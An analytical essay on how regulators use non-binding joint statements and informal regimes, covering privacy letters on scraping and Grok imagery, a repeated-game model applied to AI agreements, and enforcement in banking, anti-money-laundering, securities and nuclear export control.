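Scraping is the automated collection of data from websites. In the *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), twelve authorities told social media companies to protect their users' public profiles from unlawful scraping. They recommended measures such as limiting how many profiles one account can visit in an hour, but pointed out that many of their recommendations were already legal duties in some of their countries.

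The FTC and California's privacy agency did not sign the joint statement on data scraping. WSGR Data Advisor's *Global regulators highlight potential harms of data scraping and best practices* (2023) suggested that this was probably because of American free speech law, which has led states to exclude much public information from their privacy laws. If so, the regulators could take a joint position only where their laws overlapped, which left out the United States, home to four of the six companies addressed.

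The signatories spoke or corresponded with "several" of the six companies but did not say which ones. An industry alliance and a commercial scraping firm also approached the signatories. In October 2024 the signatories, who by then numbered sixteen, published the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024). They reported that the companies "generally confirmed" having many of the recommended measures in place. This is weak evidence of the regulators' influence, because they had written in 2023 that their expectations built on controls some companies already used.

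The exchange most clearly changed what the regulators asked for. Companies had explained that they let some outsiders collect data under contracts requiring them to obey the law. The regulators replied that such a clause was not enough unless companies also monitored and enforced it. They added that companies training AI models on data from their own platforms must comply with privacy law.

They also thanked the companies for making it possible to do this without "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". A footnote in the copy from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, identifies the enforcement they had in mind as two joint investigations of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that scraped photos of people's faces. Both had produced findings before the 2023 statement, and neither was about the six platforms. One, by Britain and Australia, had grown out of the working group's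 first confidential session in 2020. The same network can therefore lead to an investigation as well as a letter, if members with the necessary powers want one.

### AI images and the Grok investigations

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 23 February, 61 data protection authorities issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), which the JOIC, Jersey's regulator, published. They asked for robust safeguards, openness about what the systems can do, fast removal of harmful images and extra protection for children. *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), from the UK's ICO, described the statement as the authorities' "united position".

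The request from 61 regulators, none of them from the US, had the most signatories and was also the vaguest. It referred only to image generators built into "widely accessible social media platforms" and did not ask for a reply, whereas the six regulators who wrote about video calls had named five companies and set a deadline. Getting 61 regulators to agree on questions for one company is presumably harder, and some may not have wanted to prejudge an investigation.

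Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had already opened separate complaints against X and Grok's developer, xAI, on 15 January, according to his office's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In June he found that both had broken Canadian privacy law and recommended that they suspend the image tool until it had proper safeguards. They refused, and BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I can't force them to do it." He acknowledged that the companies had made some changes, but not enough to comply. The companies disputed his findings and argued that they had already removed illegal content and restricted the tool, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026).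 That same week, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit AI images on Grok's platform.

Ireland's regulator got a different answer in November when it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The regulator leads supervision of X under EU data protection law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. It went to court in 2024 over X's use of public posts to train Grok. The two requests are not quite comparable, since pausing one source of training data is probably a smaller sacrifice for X than switching off a popular tool.

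The European Commission has a separate investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should enforce those it has.

### Attorneys general and competition authorities

American state attorneys general also write joint letters, but each can sue a company under state consumer law. On 25 August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about chatbots and children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) lists thirteen recipients, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They were responding to news that internal Meta documents had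 allowed chatbots to talk romantically or sexually with children. "You will be held accountable for your decisions," the attorneys general wrote, according to 404 Media. Dozens of them wrote again that December about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions, and asked for commitments by mid-January.

Four days after the August letter, Meta announced new limits on its chatbots' conversations with teenagers. It had removed the worst passages from its guidelines before the letter, when journalists asked about them, and a US senator had also opened an inquiry. The letter may have led Meta to act sooner, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the journalists' questions and the inquiry.

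The threat to sue was real. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company, SpaceX, over Grok's images. Barmann (2026) reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Virginia argues in part that the companies falsely told consumers they were protected. The suits are not a direct follow-up to the 2025 letter, which concerned conversations rather than images. But they show how regulators can use a company's public assurances as evidence against it, which gives regulators a reason to get assurances in writing.

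Competition authorities have used joint statements more cautiously. In July 2024 the European Commission, Britain's CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC issued one on generative AI. They worried that a few companies could control the chips, data and expertise that AI developers need, and that large companies could use partnerships and investments to steer the market. They asked companies no questions and stressed that each authority would make its own decisions. Their shared concern evidently did not commit any of them to a particular result. The CMA examined the ties of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet with AI developers under British merger law, and by March 2025 had closed those cases without requiring any changes.

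### Did companies change anything they had not already planned?

Companies may answer these letters by describing what they do anyway. To test this, it helps to know whether the regulators asked for something the company wasn't already doing or planning. Most of the letters don't provide a good test. Google had already ruled out facial recognition, and the platforms already had many of the controls against scraping. Zoom announced end-to-end encryption for free and paying users in June 2020, a month before its letter, and introduced it in October.

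The Canadian and Irish requests are more informative because both regulators wanted X to stop something it was doing. X refused the Canadian regulator, which could not compel it, but gave way to the Irish regulator, which could fine it. This supports the sceptic's view of purely voluntary requests and suggests that regulators' legal powers matter more than how many of them sign a request. The evidence is limited, though, because both cases involve the same company and neither began with a joint letter.

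The sceptic's test can also miss regulators' influence. A company may plan a safeguard because it expects regulators to complain, and the change then looks voluntary because it comes before any letter. Google's decision on facial recognition could be an example, since Glass had already attracted a lot of criticism, but its reply doesn't show whether this was the reason.

The recommendations of October 2021 would make a fairer test than the original video-calling letter. By then the regulators had heard what the four companies were doing and asked for specific measures beyond that, such as end-to-end encryption by default for sensitive one-to-one calls like medical appointments. A researcher could compare each service before and after that date, but any change might be due more to competition or customer demand. The companies' internal plans would help show the cause, but a regulator can usually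 get them only through a formal investigation.

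## Which problems a statement can solve and which need enforcement

Many international agreements hold without any penalty because none of the parties would gain by breaking them, even though X's different answers to the Canadian and Irish regulators might suggest that a request without a penalty has little effect. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out which agreements need enforcement and how much.

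### Agreements that nobody wants to break

In a coordination problem, each party wants to match what the others do. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) uses the Olympic Games as an example. Several countries may compete to host the Games, but once the International Olympic Committee has picked a city, the losers don't stage rival Games. They need no treaty for this, even though the Committee isn't a governmental body.

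Guzman and Meyer put the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in the same category. Its 27 members agreed, without a treaty, to inspect foreign ships by the same procedures. The example fits imperfectly, since a port could presumably attract business by inspecting ships laxly.

Parties to a coordination problem may still disagree about which arrangement to adopt, and an explicit text can settle that. Any form of text then works about equally well, so officials can choose the one that is easiest to adopt, which is often one they can sign themselves. Guzman and Meyer conceded that they could not generally predict when states would use a treaty for coordination. One reason they suggested is that a government may not be sure that it is facing a coordination problem.

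Regulators may instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by breaking the deal whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) uses acid rain as an example. Suppose that 30% of the acid rain from Canadian pollution falls on the United States. Canada then weighs the full cost of pollution controls against only 70% of the benefit, so it has an incentive to do too little, and the United States has the same incentive. Both would be better off if both tightened their controls, but each would like the other to bear the cost.

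### The condition for keeping a deal

A promise does not remove the temptation to cheat. As Guzman pointed out, parties to a prisoner's dilemma with no enforcement can cooperate only if they face the choice repeatedly, because cheating then puts future cooperation at risk.

Suppose that two governments have agreed to hold back from something, and that each decides in every round (a year, say) whether to keep the deal. The standard model needs six quantities:

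- R is what each government gets in a round when both hold back.
- P is what each gets when both have broken the deal, and is lower than R.
- T is what a government gets in the round when it cheats and the other holds back.
- q is the chance that the other government detects the cheating in that round.
- L is a one-off penalty that the cheater suffers on detection.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.

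Once a breach is detected, the deal ends permanently and both governments get P in every round after that. A government that always keeps the deal gets R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A government that cheats once gets T immediately. With probability q, the other side catches it, and it pays L and then gets P in every later round, which is worth δP/(1 − δ). With probability 1 − q, nobody notices and the deal continues, which is worth δR/(1 − δ). Cheating is therefore worth:

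T + q[δP/(1 − δ) − L] + (1 − q)δR/(1 − δ)

Keeping the deal is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) is no smaller than this. Subtracting δR/(1 − δ) from both sides and rearranging gives the condition:

**T − R ≤ q[L + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)]**

The left side is the extra gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss from it. Checking a single act of cheating is enough, because a government that keeps cheating undetected faces the same choice each round.

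The term δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) is the value of the cooperation that a cheater would lose, a pressure Guzman and Meyer call reciprocity. They also list reputation and retaliation as reasons for states to comply, and both belong in L. In a coordination problem, T is no greater than R, so the condition holds even without monitoring.

Reciprocity can be enough even for serious matters. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union in 1979 but stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Guzman and Meyer recount that the Reagan administration declined to ratify it but announced that it would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides kept to them for several years. Satellites helped by letting each side count many of the other's missiles.

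### What the numbers show about treaties

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8, the future cooperation at stake is worth 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 8. The table shows what happens as the other quantities change.

| T | q | L | Gain from cheating | Expected cost | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Just |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 13 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 10 | Just |
| 13 | 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | No |

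When the temptation to cheat is modest, a 25% chance of detection is enough to sustain the deal without a penalty. When T is 13, even certain detection is not enough without one, because the cheater gains more in one round than it loses afterwards. A penalty of 12 sustains the deal if the other side catches half of all cheating, but if it catches only a tenth, the penalty would have to be 92.

Making a text binding does not by itself raise q, the chance of detection. It may raise L, the loss a state faces if caught, because breaking a treaty can damage its reputation and provoke reciprocal penalties even if no court is likely to rule on the breach, as Hathaway noted in *Nonbinding International Agreements*. But the condition multiplies L by q, so a penalty has little effect if violations are very hard to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is binding but has no inspectors.

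The result also depends on how much governments value the future. If δ is 0.5 instead of 0.8, future cooperation is worth only 2, and a deal with T = 5 and no penalty holds only if violations are certain to be detected. A government might discount the future this heavily if it expects to lose power soon or expects the technology to make the agreement irrelevant.

The model assumes that payoffs stay the same, that nobody is falsely accused and that the threat to end the deal is believable. Real agreements often break these assumptions. Guzman and Meyer doubted that a large group of countries would abandon an environmental agreement because one small member had cheated. They also noted that reciprocity offers no protection if a party's interests change and it comes to prefer having no deal. Ending a deal for good after a false alarm would destroy cooperation that nobody had betrayed. Governments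 may therefore prefer milder responses, but these also punish real cheating less.

### Test methods, warnings and limits on AI

Agreeing on shared methods for testing AI models is close to a coordination problem. If British and Japanese authorities test models for hacking ability in the same way, they can compare results and spare developers some duplicate work. They may argue over whose method to use, but neither gains much by secretly using another one. A joint statement or a technical memorandum should be enough.

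This changes once the results have consequences, such as delaying a model's release. A government with a favourite national company can then gain by marking leniently while claiming to use the common method. The two authorities would need some way to check each other's marking, such as repeating a sample of tests. Abbott (2000) argues more generally in *International "Standards" and International Governance* that standards play very different roles in different circumstances, and that governance arrangements differ accordingly.

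Incident warnings involve more temptation from the start. Suppose regulators agree to tell one another quickly when criminals have used a model to break into a bank. All want to receive warnings, but sending one can embarrass a national company or reveal a weakness. This resembles the case with T = 5. Serious incidents often become public, so the other regulators have a fair chance of finding out that one kept quiet, and they can stop sharing in return.

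The threat to stop sharing is weaker against a country that hosts most of the leading developers, because it would send many warnings and receive few, and so would lose little if the others stopped (R − P is small). An intelligence service that wants to exploit a flaw also has a much stronger reason to keep quiet than an embarrassed regulator. An informal network could still handle routine incidents, but it would be least reliable for some of the most valuable warnings.

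Limiting frontier development is probably the hardest of these problems. If two governments agree to keep their companies below some level of capability, either could gain a large military and commercial advantage by secretly letting its companies continue. Cheating may also be hard to detect, since a data centre can do forbidden training alongside ordinary work. Proposals for verifying AI agreements are meant to raise q. With T = 13 and q = 0.1, even a treaty with a heavy penalty fails in the model, and a joint statement with no penalty does worse.

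The model may even be too optimistic here, because it assumes that a cheater gets the same payoff as everyone else after detection. A country that had gained a lasting lead might do better after the deal collapsed than under it. If it got 4 in each later round instead of 1, the future term would be −4 instead of 8. With T = 13, the penalty would then have to be at least 14 even if detection were certain, and the other countries would have to impose it on a state that had just become stronger. Detection would therefore be most useful before the forbidden training finished.

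On the other hand, T may be lower than people fear. If a government believes that an uncontrolled model would endanger its own people as much as anyone else's, it may gain nothing by building one alone. The governments then have a coordination problem, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Inspections would still help, mainly by reassuring them. People who disagree about whether limits on AI need a strong treaty often disagree about T, which is hard to estimate for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

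### Why governments choose informality when cheating pays

Governments also use non-binding texts for problems where they can gain by cheating, which is puzzling. Guzman remarked that it would be odd for two companies to negotiate a complex contract and then deliberately make it unenforceable. States have weaker means of enforcement than companies, so one might expect them to use every means they have.

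Many writers attribute this to flexibility. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that informal bargains, which he called "willows not oaks" (quoted in Guzman), adapt more easily than treaties. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal argued that softer forms help states when they don't understand a problem well enough to foresee what a binding rule would do. States seem to be in that position with frontier AI.

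Guzman objected that flexibility applies to both sides. A government wants freedom for itself but not for its partner, and a promise that either can drop is worth less to both. The parties can also make a treaty flexible by including an escape clause or a short notice period for withdrawal. He did not think that states choose soft law because they dislike risk, since a state has so many agreements that a bad result in one matters little. This argument seems weaker for frontier AI, where one agreement could matter more than hundreds of others.

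In 2010, Guzman and Meyer accepted a narrower case for flexibility. If a rule may become outdated, mild consequences for breaking it let a state depart from it and press the others to follow, which can be quicker than renegotiating. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could be such a rule, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. But mild consequences also do less to deter ordinary cheating.

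Kal Raustiala, a law professor, argued in 2005 that a government can often get more demanding promises from others if it agrees not to make them binding. Guzman and Meyer agreed and thought the informal text could then change behaviour more than a treaty would. But a government usually gains more by breaking a more demanding promise, and informality lowers L. Giving up binding force for more demanding promises is therefore most attractive where detection is good and each side has a lot of future cooperation to lose.

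Guzman's own explanation is that punishment between states is wasteful. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other company, but when a state breaks an agreement, the injured state does not gain the reputation that the other loses. Two governments that expect occasional breaches may therefore prefer a weaker agreement, because breaking it causes smaller losses.

In one example, two states each get 5 if both comply with an agreement and nothing if both break it. Without a procedure for settling disputes, they comply half the time, so each expects 2.5. A procedure raises compliance to 60%, but each state also suffers a reputational loss of 2 after a breach. Each then expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 and is better off without the procedure. If the procedure raised compliance to 70%, each would expect 2.9 and would want it.

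Guzman's result depends on breaches that happen despite the penalty, perhaps because of an economic shock. In the repeated game above, a large enough penalty deters all cheating, so it is never imposed. His result also depends on breaches doing fairly little harm. If a breach left each state 10 worse off before any reputational loss, his first procedure would improve the expected result from −2.5 to −1.8. For AI agreements meant to prevent a disaster, avoiding the losses from penalties is therefore a poor reason to leave out enforcement. States could also avoid these losses by paying each other damages. Guzman observed that they almost never do so outside the EU, and did not try to explain why.

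Informal texts can coexist with treaties or lead to them, but Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding instruments often work against each other. For instance, a government that dislikes a treaty's rules could promote a rival set of principles.

### Agreements that bypass parliament

A government may also choose an informal text because it doesn't want to ask its legislature to approve a treaty, or expects the legislature to refuse. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that states choose informal bodies when domestic constraints make a formal one undesirable or unachievable. He adds that independent negotiators like informality because it preserves their autonomy. If states disagree about the form, the more powerful ones can get the form they prefer.

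Guzman and Meyer thought scholars had overstated explanations of this kind. Authoritarian governments rarely have a legislature that can stop them, and in systems like Britain's the executive normally controls parliament. Even in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, the president can instead seek a simple majority in both houses or, in some areas, make a binding executive agreement alone.

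But the American record gives this explanation considerable support. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and the Obama administration about five. Binding executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year to 148. The three law professors collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, although they had to sue three government departments to get some of them. Although their collection was incomplete, the non-binding agreements in it were beginning to outnumber binding ones by 2016.

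The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the best-known example of a government choosing a non-binding agreement because it did not think it could get a treaty passed. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The Obama administration also insisted that the emissions pledges in the Paris climate agreement be non-binding, for much the same reason.

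Officials also gave Bradley and colleagues more ordinary reasons for choosing non-binding agreements. A manager at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred them because Congress might cut a project's funding. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that many foreign counterparts could sign only non-binding agreements at agency level, and that a binding agreement could take years. These reasons apply to much of the cooperation between AI regulators, who often share information or research and are not trying to avoid a vote.

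Democratic oversight can suffer either way. For decades, US agencies did not have to report non-binding agreements to Congress, publish them or even tell the State Department about them. Bypassing the legislature can also make a promise less credible, because an open debate and vote would show foreign governments how much support it has. But a non-binding agreement doesn't change American law, which limits what a president can do with one. Obama had to carry out his promises on Iran and climate with powers Congress had already granted.

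In December 2022, Congress extended its disclosure rules to some non-binding agreements, effective September 2023. The executive must now report these agreements to Congress, explain their legal basis and publish them. The rules cover an agreement if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. Each agency that makes such agreements must appoint a compliance officer, and government auditors must check the State Department's reporting at least every three years.

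Bradley and colleagues had reason to be cautious about whether disclosure would work. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) had already criticised the older rules for binding agreements. Other countries have had trouble keeping even internal records complete. The Czech Republic set up a non-public register of non-binding agreements, but its foreign ministry's legal adviser admitted that some agreements are missing from it.

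The American reform gives Congress information about significant non-binding agreements but no vote on them. An agreement to limit frontier AI would almost certainly count as significant. A memorandum on test methods might not, in which case it would have to be disclosed only if a senior committee member asked for it. The law exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a non-binding deal on military AI could remain undisclosed however important it was.

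## How non-binding regimes have been enforced

Bank supervisors, financial crime officials, securities regulators and nuclear exporters have each found ways to impose the penalty for cheating (L in the model of repeated cooperation) without a treaty or a court. Their methods have worked much better on some countries than on others.

### Bank capital: domestic rules and graded reviews

In June 1974 West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, after other banks had paid it German marks but before they had received their dollars in New York. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich economies responded by setting up the Basel Committee at the end of that year. It now has 45 members, all central banks or supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. The Committee decides by consensus, and its members commit to writing its standards into their own rules.

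The Committee's 1988 accord dealt with capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. By the end of 1992, banks were to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted for half and needed $4.

Commercial pressure helped produce the accord. In January 1987 American and British authorities published their own joint plan, and other countries' banks faced possibly having to meet it to do business in New York and London. This gave their governments a good reason to agree on a common version. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard, most of which had no seat on the Committee.

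Since 2012 the Committee has also graded its members. Experts from other member countries compare a country's rules with the agreed text and publish one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Several countries corrected their rules during their assessments, which is probably the best evidence that the reviews have an effect. But the assessors can't penalize a member that accepts a bad grade. In December 2014 they rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption, and its banks continued to do business abroad.

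The last part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, has been a harder test. Large banks may use their own models to estimate risk, and supervisors suspected that some models understated it. In December 2017 the Committee agreed on a floor, under which a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the floor raises the bank's figure to $72.5 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank then needs $5.8 billion in capital instead of $4 billion.

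Members were supposed to apply this package from January 2022, but the Committee moved the date to January 2023 during the pandemic. Most of the largest jurisdictions missed both dates.

| Jurisdiction | The last Basel III package |
|---|---|
| Japan | Applied to large international banks from March 2024 |
| Canada | Applied from 2023, but regulators stopped raising the floor in 2025 |
| EU | Mostly applied from January 2025, with trading rules postponed to 2027 |
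| Britain | Postponed to January 2027, and one part to 2028 |
| United States | No final rule by the start of 2026 |

American regulators proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall. Banks campaigned against them. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a much milder version, but the regulators didn't adopt that either. Officials in London and Brussels postponed parts of their own rules, citing the uncertainty in America. Worries about competition had helped the standard to spread in 1988, but this time they slowed it down, because officials didn't want their banks to face stricter rules than their American rivals did.

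The Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose chair wrote to the G20 about AI in August 2026, monitors this process. G20 leaders set it up in 2009 to coordinate the bodies that write financial standards, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its members agree to undergo peer reviews, and it reports to the G20 on who has adopted which reforms. In 2011 it publicly named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative on sharing information. It also reports on late adoption of Basel rules, but the governments that receive those reports include those whose regulators are late.

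### Money laundering: a list that banks read

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and later extended its mandate to terrorist financing. It has about 40 members. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards, although these countries had little part in writing them.

Experts from other countries and international organisations visit each country roughly once a decade and rate its laws and how well they work. A country with enough failing marks becomes eligible for public listing, but first gets time to improve. FATF puts countries that have agreed to fix their problems on what is commonly called the grey list, which carries no formal restrictions, and puts the worst cases on a blacklist. It has asked governments to take countermeasures, such as restricting financial transactions,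 only against Iran and North Korea.

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained how FATF's list, which has no legal force, can still raise costs for the countries on it. National laws require banks to look more closely at risky customers, and regulators fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for instance, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need a defensible way to decide which customers are risky, and FATF's list is easy to add to their risk models. Customers in a listed country then wait longer and pay more for transfers, and some foreign banks stop serving the country. Local banks, which normally resist regulation, start asking their government for stricter laws.

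Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested this account by comparing when listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime and how much foreign banks lent to them over time. She concluded that listing led banks to move money away and significantly increased the number of countries with such laws. About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. In quarterly banking data for 2010 to 2015, listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in lending from foreign banks.

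The estimate for lending is fragile. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. One problem is that many countries don't publish regular figures on debt, interest rates and the other variables Morse controlled for, so her lending model covered only ten of the 47 listed countries, with 656 quarterly observations. Without those controls, the sample grows to 2,680 observations and the estimated fall in lending shrinks to 2–3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

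More recent work supports Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated that grey-listing reduces inflows of banking and investment money by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in developing and emerging economies. To separate the effect of listing from a country's other troubles, they used an algorithm to choose from a large set of economic controls and, in a second method, looked for a sudden break when FATF published its decision. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks don't quickly rebuild relationships they have ended. They also cited earlier research on payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before.

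Grey-listing probably costs a typical developing country something, although the size of the loss is uncertain. Morse's claim about laws could hold even if the loss is small, since a finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave may change the law before anyone finds out whether they would. Fear of the list may also have led countries that never appeared on it to change their laws, which makes the claim harder to test by looking only at listed countries.

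FATF's best-known failure is the gap between the laws countries pass and what their banks and prosecutors do. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reported that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. When researchers posed as suspicious customers in field experiments, many banks failed to screen them properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. FATF also concluded in 2025 that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

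It is also unclear whether listing reduces terrorism. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still rising in listed countries three years after listing. This doesn't support the idea that better laws soon make people safer, but it doesn't show that listing failed either, since those countries might have suffered more attacks without it.

FATF has sometimes put pressure on its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, which Austria then abolished, and it later used the same threat to get Turkey to pass a law on terrorist financing. Lawfare counted at least eighteen American allies among the countries FATF has listed, so an alliance with the United States does not guarantee protection. Still, GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* warned that member governments can manoeuvre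 politically over FATF's decisions. Listing also has little effect on a government that is already cut off from foreign banks. North Korea has been on the list for many years and has not complied.

### Securities regulators: help for those who can help

A securities regulator investigating a foreign company often needs bank records or witnesses from the company's home country, where the regulator has no authority. Treaties on legal assistance existed before 2002, but governments had designed them mainly for criminal cases, and securities investigations are often civil. A country could also refuse to help if the conduct wasn't illegal under its own law. Requests through the courts could take years.

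After the attacks of 11 September 2001, political leaders wanted regulators to trace terrorist money more quickly. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators, responded with a Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding in 2002. Signatories state that they intend to give one another records, testimony and other help. The memorandum isn't a treaty, and no court can hear a dispute about it. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* (2022) recorded eight signatories in the first year and 129 by the twentieth anniversary.

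Joining the memorandum is demanding, according to two studies that Silvers (2021), an accounting professor at the University of Utah, attached when he wrote to the FSB about the supervision of banks' suppliers. An applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire about its legal powers, and a team of regulators from other countries, usually nine, checks the answers. If bank secrecy laws would stop the applicant from sharing records, its legislature has to create an exception first. In Silvers's illustrative timeline, based on real applicants, a regulator signs about a year after it starts work on the legal changes.

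IOSCO also pressed its members to join. In 2005 it gave them five years to sign or risk losing their votes in the organisation. The FSB and the International Monetary Fund take membership into account when they assess a country's financial system.

To measure the results, Silvers studied 1,652 foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges from 1995 to 2010, counting each company in each year as one observation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action in 0.63% of observations without the memorandum and 1.92% of those with it. These rates alone don't show the memorandum's effect, because most of the observations without it are from earlier years, and American enforcement became stricter after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002.

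Countries joined at different times, which helps with this problem. In any one year, Silvers could compare companies whose home regulator had applied to join with companies whose regulator had not. After he adjusted for country, year, company size, recent private lawsuits and other factors, the odds of an SEC action were still 2.18 times as high with the memorandum. The result barely changed when he left out Canada and Britain, two of the countries with the most companies in the sample. But it rests on fewer than 150 enforcement actions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

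Investors also seem to have expected better protection under the memorandum. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 18% to 35% for shares listed abroad once the regulators in both countries had joined, which suggests that traders saw less risk. Silvers's second study linked the memorandum to an 11% rise in cross-border share investment between pairs of member countries. Lang, Maffett and colleagues found in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (2020) that investors in signatory countries put $110 billion more into foreign companies listed in the United States, relative to a comparison group. These findings don't prove that there was less fraud.

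Signing the memorandum did not guarantee cooperation. China's securities regulator joined in 2007, but for years Chinese authorities resisted handing over auditors' working papers on Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove such companies from American exchanges if US inspectors could not examine their auditors. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022. By then IOSCO had written an Enhanced memorandum that explicitly covers audit papers. According to LexBlog, it could strengthen cross-border investigations if enough regulators adopted it.

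### Nuclear exports: control of supply

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began meeting to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 member governments, including all the major exporters. The group makes decisions by consensus and has no treaty of its own.

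Members apply the guidelines through their export licensing laws, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence can face prosecution at home. After inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret weapons programme, the group added controls on such goods in 1992. That year it also made it a general rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, except for the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. A refused order would often go to a competitor if members did not coordinate, so a member that refuses a sale for fear that the goods will help make a weapon tells the others, who are supposed to consult it before approving a similar sale.

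We can't easily count the weapons that countries failed to build because they couldn't buy the parts. India provides indirect evidence that the restrictions hurt. It was cut off from most foreign uranium, and by 2008 it was running its reactors far below capacity. Other buyers got around the group. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who sold uranium enrichment technology to Libya and other countries, had some of the parts made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member.

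The group's most famous failure was its decision on 6 September 2008 to exempt India from the rule on inspections. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors, but the United States, the group's most powerful member, wanted to sell it nuclear technology and lobbied heavily for the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had been among the most reluctant members, and any one of them could have blocked the decision. In return for the exemption, India repeated its promise not to test weapons, and agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme and open those reactors to inspectors.

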